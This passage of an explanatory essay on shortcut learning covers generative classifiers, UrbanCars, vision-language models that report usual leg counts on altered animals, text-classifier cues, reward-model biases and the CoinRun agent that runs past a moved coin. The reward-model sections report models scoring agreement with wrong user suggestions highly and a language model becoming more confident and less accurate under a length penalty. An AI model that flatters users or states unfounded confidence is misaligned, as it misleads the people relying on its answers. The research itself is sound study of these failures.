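All the methods so far use a classifier that goes directly from a picture to a label. A generative classifier instead learns what pictures of each class look like. To decide whether a new picture shows a dog or a cat, it calculates how probable the picture would be under each label. If both labels are equally common, it chooses the label under which the picture is more probable.

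Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers are less prone to learning shortcuts during training. Once an ordinary classifier can confidently label most of the training pictures by their backgrounds, its errors on those pictures are small and do little to push the weights towards the intended cue. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, so it continues to learn about the bird after it has learned about the water.

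The two collections of dog and cat photos show when this should help. In the collection of 200 photos, a picture with a snout and grass has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 among the dogs and 0.1 × 0.05 among the cats. The ratio is 171 to 1, the same as in the trained neuron, so the generative classifier relies on grass just as much. But in the collection of 100 photos, every dog and no cat shows a snout. A picture with a snout therefore has a probability of 0 among the cats, and the snout alone determines the answer, whatever the background. Logistic regression on the same photos still kept a grass weight of about 1.1.

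Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with simple classifiers of both kinds. When the intended cue varied little within each class, the generative classifier did equally well whether or not the incidental cue matched the label. When they made the intended cue four times as variable, the generative classifier consistently did worse than logistic regression, even on data with the usual link between the incidental cue and the label.

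The image classifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image. Each classifier adds random noise to a picture and uses the model to estimate that noise once for each possible label. It repeats this with different random noise and picks the label with the smallest average error. The classifiers for online comments use a language model that calculates the probability of the text given each label.

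The table compares ordinary and generative classifiers. "Usual data" means an in-distribution test. For tissue slides, the harder test uses a hospital that was not in the training data. For satellite images, it uses the worst region in a later period. For the other datasets, it uses the group on which the classifier does worst.

| Task | Ordinary, usual data | Ordinary, harder test | Generative, usual data | Generative, harder test |
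|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five harder tests without any information about the incidental cues. But their accuracy on the usual data was slightly lower for hair colour and almost 11 points lower for comments.

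Li and colleagues also checked whether the image models' larger size explained the difference. Larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. For comments, they trained a classifier of the same size to predict both the text and the label, without making the text prediction depend on the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 61.4% for the generative version, so learning to predict text was not enough by itself.

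They trained all these networks from scratch to make the comparison fair. This explains why ordinary training reached only 32.2% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for Roder and Schweighofer's network, which had first been trained on ImageNet. The generative classifier's 79.4% is less impressive next to 74.9%, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

The main practical obstacle is how much computation each answer takes. With four breeds and 100 random noise patterns, for example, a diffusion classifier would run its network 400 times per picture, whereas an ordinary classifier runs once. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "impractically high" at present.

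### When there are several incidental cues

Most of these tests involve one known incidental cue, but real photos may contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test classifiers on pictures with two. The classifier has to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each picture has a background and an additional object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the type of car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the object. Only 0.25% of the pictures have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

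The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 loses, compared with an in-distribution test, when one or both cues contradict the label.

| Method | Cues labelled in training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
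| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New final layer | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New final layer | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| New final layer | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When Group DRO receives only the background labels, the network relies less on the background but more than twice as much on the additional object. With only the object labels, the reverse happens. This is probably because the unlabelled cue still matches the car in 95% of the pictures, so using it becomes the easiest remaining way to reduce the loss. In the first case, someone who tested only for the background would see an improvement and miss the increased reliance on the object.

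Labelling both cues reduces the accuracy drops for both, but in-distribution accuracy falls from 97.6% to 91.6% with Group DRO and to 89.7% with a new final layer. With the new final layer, accuracy also still drops by 45.2 points when both cues are wrong. UrbanCars therefore supports the idea that the network has already learned the intended features and only weights them badly less well than Waterbirds does, although the new layer may also be limited because few pictures have two wrong cues.

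Some methods try to do without labels by training a network briefly and treating its mistakes as the exceptions. In UrbanCars, the result depends on when the brief training stops. After one pass through the pictures, the network relied mainly on the background, and after two passes it relied on the background and the object about equally. When one such method, Just Train Twice, used the mistakes after one pass, it reduced the drop for a wrong background to 8.1 points but increased the drop for a wrong object to 13.3. When it used the mistakes after two passes, the drops were 23.3 points for a wrong background and 5.3 for a wrong object.

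The researchers found the same problem in ImageNet, where many training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test photos lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining final layers on photos redrawn with other textures made the network less dependent on texture, but a watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30.

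Their own remedy trains several final layers on the same features, each using pictures with one kind of cue altered. An additional layer estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the other layers' scores accordingly. On UrbanCars, the drops in accuracy were only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and accuracy on the usual data was 96.7%. The method requires knowing which kinds of cue to alter, but not labelling the cues in individual pictures.

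### Missing labels and ordinary training

Some methods that don't use labels in training still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that Just Train Twice and several similar methods do this. On hospital records of patients with acute heart disease, some of these methods did substantially worse than ordinary training when they had no such labels.

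Gourabathina and colleagues also prove a limit of Group DRO when its list of groups is incomplete. For at least one group in any division of the data, leaving that group out means that either ordinary training already does as well as possible on Group DRO's objective for the remaining groups, or Group DRO can produce a classifier with a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training would. They stress that this doesn't mean every omitted group ends up with a higher loss.

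Their own method takes the photos for which a network gives the correct label a low probability and finds the directions in the network's internal features along which those photos vary most. It then corrects the final layer only along those directions. With no information about groups, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. On the heart records, though, it improved on ordinary training by only 0.9 points.

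Ordinary training can give very different results depending on how people do it. On the three versions of Spawrious with one usual setting, Roder and Schweighofer's ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 4 to 17 points higher on average than Lynch and colleagues' did, although both were pretrained on ImageNet. Most of these differences are larger than the 2 to 6 points that Group DRO added in the later experiment. A new method can therefore look better than it is if its designers compare it with a poorly tuned classifier.

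Much of an improvement can also come from a simple change that ignores the incidental cue. On CelebA, Li, Kumar and Pathak gave the blond and non-blond classes equal weight in training, without using information about gender. This raised an ordinary classifier's worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier's 69.4%.

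## Does the same thing happen in large vision-language and language models?

The classifiers described so far learned from collections made for one task. The hundreds of millions of web pictures used to train a large model probably include many dogs on sofas and at least some cows on beaches, exceptions that a small collection lacks. But as with the 200 photos, more pictures help only if the link between animal and surroundings is weaker among them, and photos posted online also tend to show cows in pastures.

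### Animals in unusual places

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, combines a network for pictures with a network for text. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To use it as a classifier, people write a phrase for each label and choose the phrase whose numbers best match the picture's. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports how accurately it classified the pasted birds of Waterbirds:

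| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP was trained on web pictures instead of the Waterbirds training set, but its accuracy on waterbirds was still 18.2 percentage points lower when the background was land. Its worst-group accuracy of 70.1% is no better than the 74.6% of Wang and Lu's ResNet-50, which was trained on pictures where bird and background matched 95% of the time. A modified model trained on only 12 million pictures was less sensitive to the background, so this sensitivity did not depend only on the amount of data.

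The CounterAnimal dataset (2024) uses real photos instead of pasted ones. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as 45 kinds of animals from the nature app iNaturalist, split into photos with usual habitats and photos with unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. A model that does worse on the unusual set seems to rely on the background. But *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that the split depends on CLIP's own accuracy. If people select settings partly because CLIP does badly in them, CLIP will score lower there even if the cause is something other than the background, such as the animals being smaller or partly hidden.

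Newer vision-language models feed the output of a vision encoder into a language model, which can then answer questions about a picture. Such encoders also pick up traces of the camera. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) mention a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed common objects from photos of their usual scenes and asked models whether the objects were there. The models often answered yes. The surroundings were a harmful cue by Lynch and colleagues' criterion, because they were enough to produce the label without the object. However, naming the object in the question may itself push a model towards "yes".

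### A chicken with three legs

Vo and colleagues avoided such questions by asking models to count. They used an image editor to add a leg to pictures of 23 kinds of birds and 68 kinds of mammals, giving the birds three legs and the mammals five, and asked how many legs each animal had. Six other tasks included counting the stripes on altered logos, the pieces on altered chessboards and the stars on altered flags. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures and the average for all seven tasks. All scores are from 2025.

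| Model | Legs | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| o3 | 0.9% | 18.5% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 20.3% |
| Grok-4 | 2.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 30.7% |
| Moondream-2B | 74.4% | 33.3% |

The first five models made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People counted the legs almost perfectly after a two-second look.

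Moondream-2B is a small model whose developers explicitly trained it to count. Its result shows that the extra legs are visible enough to count and that suitable training helps. Among general models, size didn't help. The larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones. GPT-5 counted the chess pieces correctly in 84.7% of the pictures, compared with at most 44.1% for the five earlier models, so models released in 2026 may do considerably better than those in this table.

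### A cue in the photo or an expectation

The grass in the dog photos is a cue in the picture, but a model that reports two legs on a three-legged chicken may be relying on its language model, which has also learned from text that chickens have two legs. Three of Vo and colleagues' experiments help to distinguish these explanations.

One experiment used grids of dots or tally marks in which the number per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models couldn't have learned facts about these grids beforehand, because the researchers had invented them. They still counted the marks correctly in the cell that broke the pattern only 22.4% of the time, and 43.5% of their answers matched the number that would have fit the pattern. The misleading evidence was in the picture itself, as it is when grass in the background misleads an image classifier.

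In another test, the researchers wrote the subject's name above the picture, for example "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes. This lowered average accuracy across all the tasks from 17.1% to 12.6%, even though the pictures themselves were the same. A name can only have this effect if the model has already learned which features usually go with it.

Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.1% and more than halved the share of answers that matched the usual number. This may be because the background is a cue for the answer, or because it makes the subject easier to recognise and so strengthens the expectation of the usual number.

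Vo and colleagues also tested where the information about the fifth leg gets lost. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time, but the full model was right only 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

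The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simple classifier had learned from 5,598 labelled pictures and the full model received none. The full model also got only 65.5% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, so it counts poorly even when it has no expectation about the number. But the same kind of classifier still reached 89.1% when trained on the language model's last layer, so the information about the fifth leg was available almost to the end but hardly affected the answer. The network trained on Waterbirds had a similar fault, because its final layer gave too little weight to the features that distinguished the birds.

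### Shortcuts in text classifiers

Text classifiers learn incidental cues from words. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain the word "never". A negation alone doesn't make two sentences contradict each other, so the word is an incidental cue, as grass is for image classifiers.

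Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for such cues in August 2026:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The method keeps a pattern only if it goes with one label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It then looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will give its usual label too often there.
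4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label clearly falls, the classifier uses the pattern.

The last step matters because a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. The method selected ten patterns in MNLI and confirmed nine of them for a classifier based on BERT and six for one based on RoBERTa, two older language models. When the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", the odds of "contradiction" are about ten times as high, but neither classifier depended on this pattern.

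Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to film reviews, where it found strong links between certain words and the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable". None of the 13 patterns they could test noticeably affected the classifier's answers. They expected this, because such words are relevant evidence for the task. The edits may also have had little effect because an edit that must keep a review favourable leaves plenty of other favourable words in it.

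The edits are not perfectly controlled. Of 100 edits checked, six did not preserve the correct label. When a text contains several patterns, the editing model removes them together, so the measured effect can overstate each pattern's contribution.

The discovered patterns can replace hand-made group labels in some remedies. In online comments, words for religions or ethnic groups can be incidental cues for "toxic". Retraining BERT's final layer on groups balanced using the patterns raised worst-group accuracy on these comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. The same remedy didn't help on sentence pairs.

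RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT. After ordinary training, it scored 74.5% on HANS, a test in which shared words make one sentence seem to imply another when it doesn't, while BERT scored 52.4%. But RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy on the comments was about 3 points lower than BERT's. Better pretraining therefore reduced reliance on one incidental cue but not on another.

### Reward models

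Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training with a classifier-like program called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train the reward model on these comparisons until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual formula is the one from the dog neuron, applied to the difference between two scores:

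probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A reward model can therefore learn any property that distinguishes the preferred answers from the others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several widely used reward models. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers so that the two in each pair differed mainly in one property. Models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of the pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%.

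The neuron's arithmetic suggests how a preference of 65.5% could become one of 89.5%. If two answers differed only by a list, training would settle on a score ln(65.5/34.5) = 0.64 higher for the one with the list. This advantage is small, but that answer would score higher every time. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which answer scored higher, so their percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong.

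A preference for lists isn't necessarily a fault. People who judged the same rewritten pairs mostly liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For needless jargon and vague statements, the models disagreed with the majority in more than half. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse, the equivalent of adding photos of cats on grass, reduced the average disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

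### Long answers and agreeable answers

Newer reward models can instead prefer shorter answers. In March 2026, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length, then between the wrong answer and a wordier version of the correct one, almost three times as long. An older model chose the correct answer about half the time when the lengths were similar and much more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was long, which suggests that some of these developers overcorrected.

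Fein and colleagues measured agreement with the user on questions that each reward model could answer correctly without help. They added a suggestion to the user's message and checked how often the model gave the suggested answer the highest score.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
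| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last one. All five models also preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with "I'm not entirely sure" in front.

To correct a model's preference for answers of a certain length, the researchers averaged its internal activity for long correct answers and for short correct ones, then removed the direction that separates the two averages. This reduced the effect of length, and a similar correction reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. They could not reduce harmful agreement with users without also losing some useful agreement or accepting other disadvantages. A user's suggestion is often right, so it is a useful cue for the reward model, as grass was for the neuron.

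### What happened to the trained models

A language model doesn't always pick up the preferences of the reward model used to train it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward model they call Skywork-Llama-8B, which scores direct answers higher than hesitant ones. The language model's answers expressed about as much confidence after training as before, and its accuracy on factual questions stayed the same.

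The trouble began when the researchers subtracted a penalty for length, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes:

new reward = old reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

They trained four copies of the model with each of three values of λ, namely 0, 4 and 8. With the strongest penalty, the answers were shorter, as intended, but they changed in other ways too:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
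|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the correction would have looked successful to someone who checked only that and length. Lamparth and colleagues think the training pressure moved from length to confidence, because phrases that express doubt also make an answer longer. Group DRO had a similar side effect on UrbanCars, where reducing the use of the background increased the use of the additional object. But the length experiment doesn't show that the higher confidence caused the errors. They may have occurred because shorter answers leave less room for working out the right one.

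From GPT-5.1 onwards, ChatGPT's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and traced them to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. A feedback loop in training had spread the habit to those other responses.

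OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it showed the habit of mentioning goblins although it never had that personality. No one had intended to reward mentions of goblins, but in the rewarded examples, answers that contained them tended to score higher.

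### An agent that runs past the coin

An agent is a program that chooses actions instead of labels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing agents. Each level starts with a character at the far left and a coin at the far right, with obstacles in between. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin. But in every level, running to the right end also leads to the coin, so an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right end earn the same reward.

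In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill at the game.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), gives figures for an agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in a random place, the agent didn't seek it out and ran right past it. It still collected the coin in 59.1% of the levels, but a character running to the right will often touch the coin by accident. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5% of the levels, and the study suggests that the 3.6-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at surviving.

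*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to collect it anywhere in the level. Such levels are like photos of dogs on sofas, because running to the end no longer works as well as going to the coin.

### Where the comparison with the dog neuron holds

The training examples fit more than one rule in the cases of the coin, the word "never" and the chicken's legs, just as they did with the stars and moons. A model can count the legs, for example, or recognise the chicken and give the usual number. People discover which rule the model has learned only when the rules give different answers.

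The text classifiers also show that the training examples alone don't determine which cues a model uses. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same sentence pairs, but three patterns associated with "contradiction" affected only BERT's answers. The starting weights had a similar effect in the neuron with grass and daylight.

### Where it weakens

The dog neuron's only inputs are the cues, so making it ignore the grass requires changing a weight. A vision-language model accepts instructions along with the picture, so in principle an instruction can change how it treats the cues without retraining.

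Simple instructions achieved little in Vo and colleagues' tests. Telling the five original models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on the picture raised their average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Examples and hints had a larger effect on one of the two models that the researchers tested with them. In the leg task, they showed the models labelled pictures of a normal and an altered animal and added that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs:

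| | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, question only | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct, with examples and hint | 60.8% | 8.3% |
| Usual number, question only | 79.7% | 97.3% |
| Usual number, with examples and hint | 30.4% | 13.0% |

GPT-4.1 improved by more than 50 points without any change to its weights, which the dog neuron cannot do. The hint nearly eliminated o4-mini's usual answer, but most of the new answers were also wrong. A model can therefore stop following an expectation and still fail to use the intended cue. The hint also gives away part of the answer, and a user who already knows the animal is unusual has less need to ask.

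A reasoning model can also write out intermediate steps and reconsider, whereas the neuron adds up its cues once. On altered chessboards, the three reasoning models among the original five scored 26.7% to 44.1%, and the other two scored about 9%. But on the animals' legs, all three reasoning models scored below 1%. Across a subset of the tasks, as the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. The decline doesn't prove that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because models may write more about pictures they find difficult.

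Some models can also crop or enlarge a picture before answering. This raised o4-mini's average accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used its tools for 29.7% of the questions. It did better when it spent more time using the tools.

Incidental cues do more harm in a reward model than in the neuron because the language model changes its answers to get higher scores. The 200 dog and cat photos stay the same whatever weights the neuron has, but the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. It is as if the photographers found out which pictures the neuron accepts and moved more cats onto lawns. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction works, because a correction with the same test results can improve one language model and make another worse.
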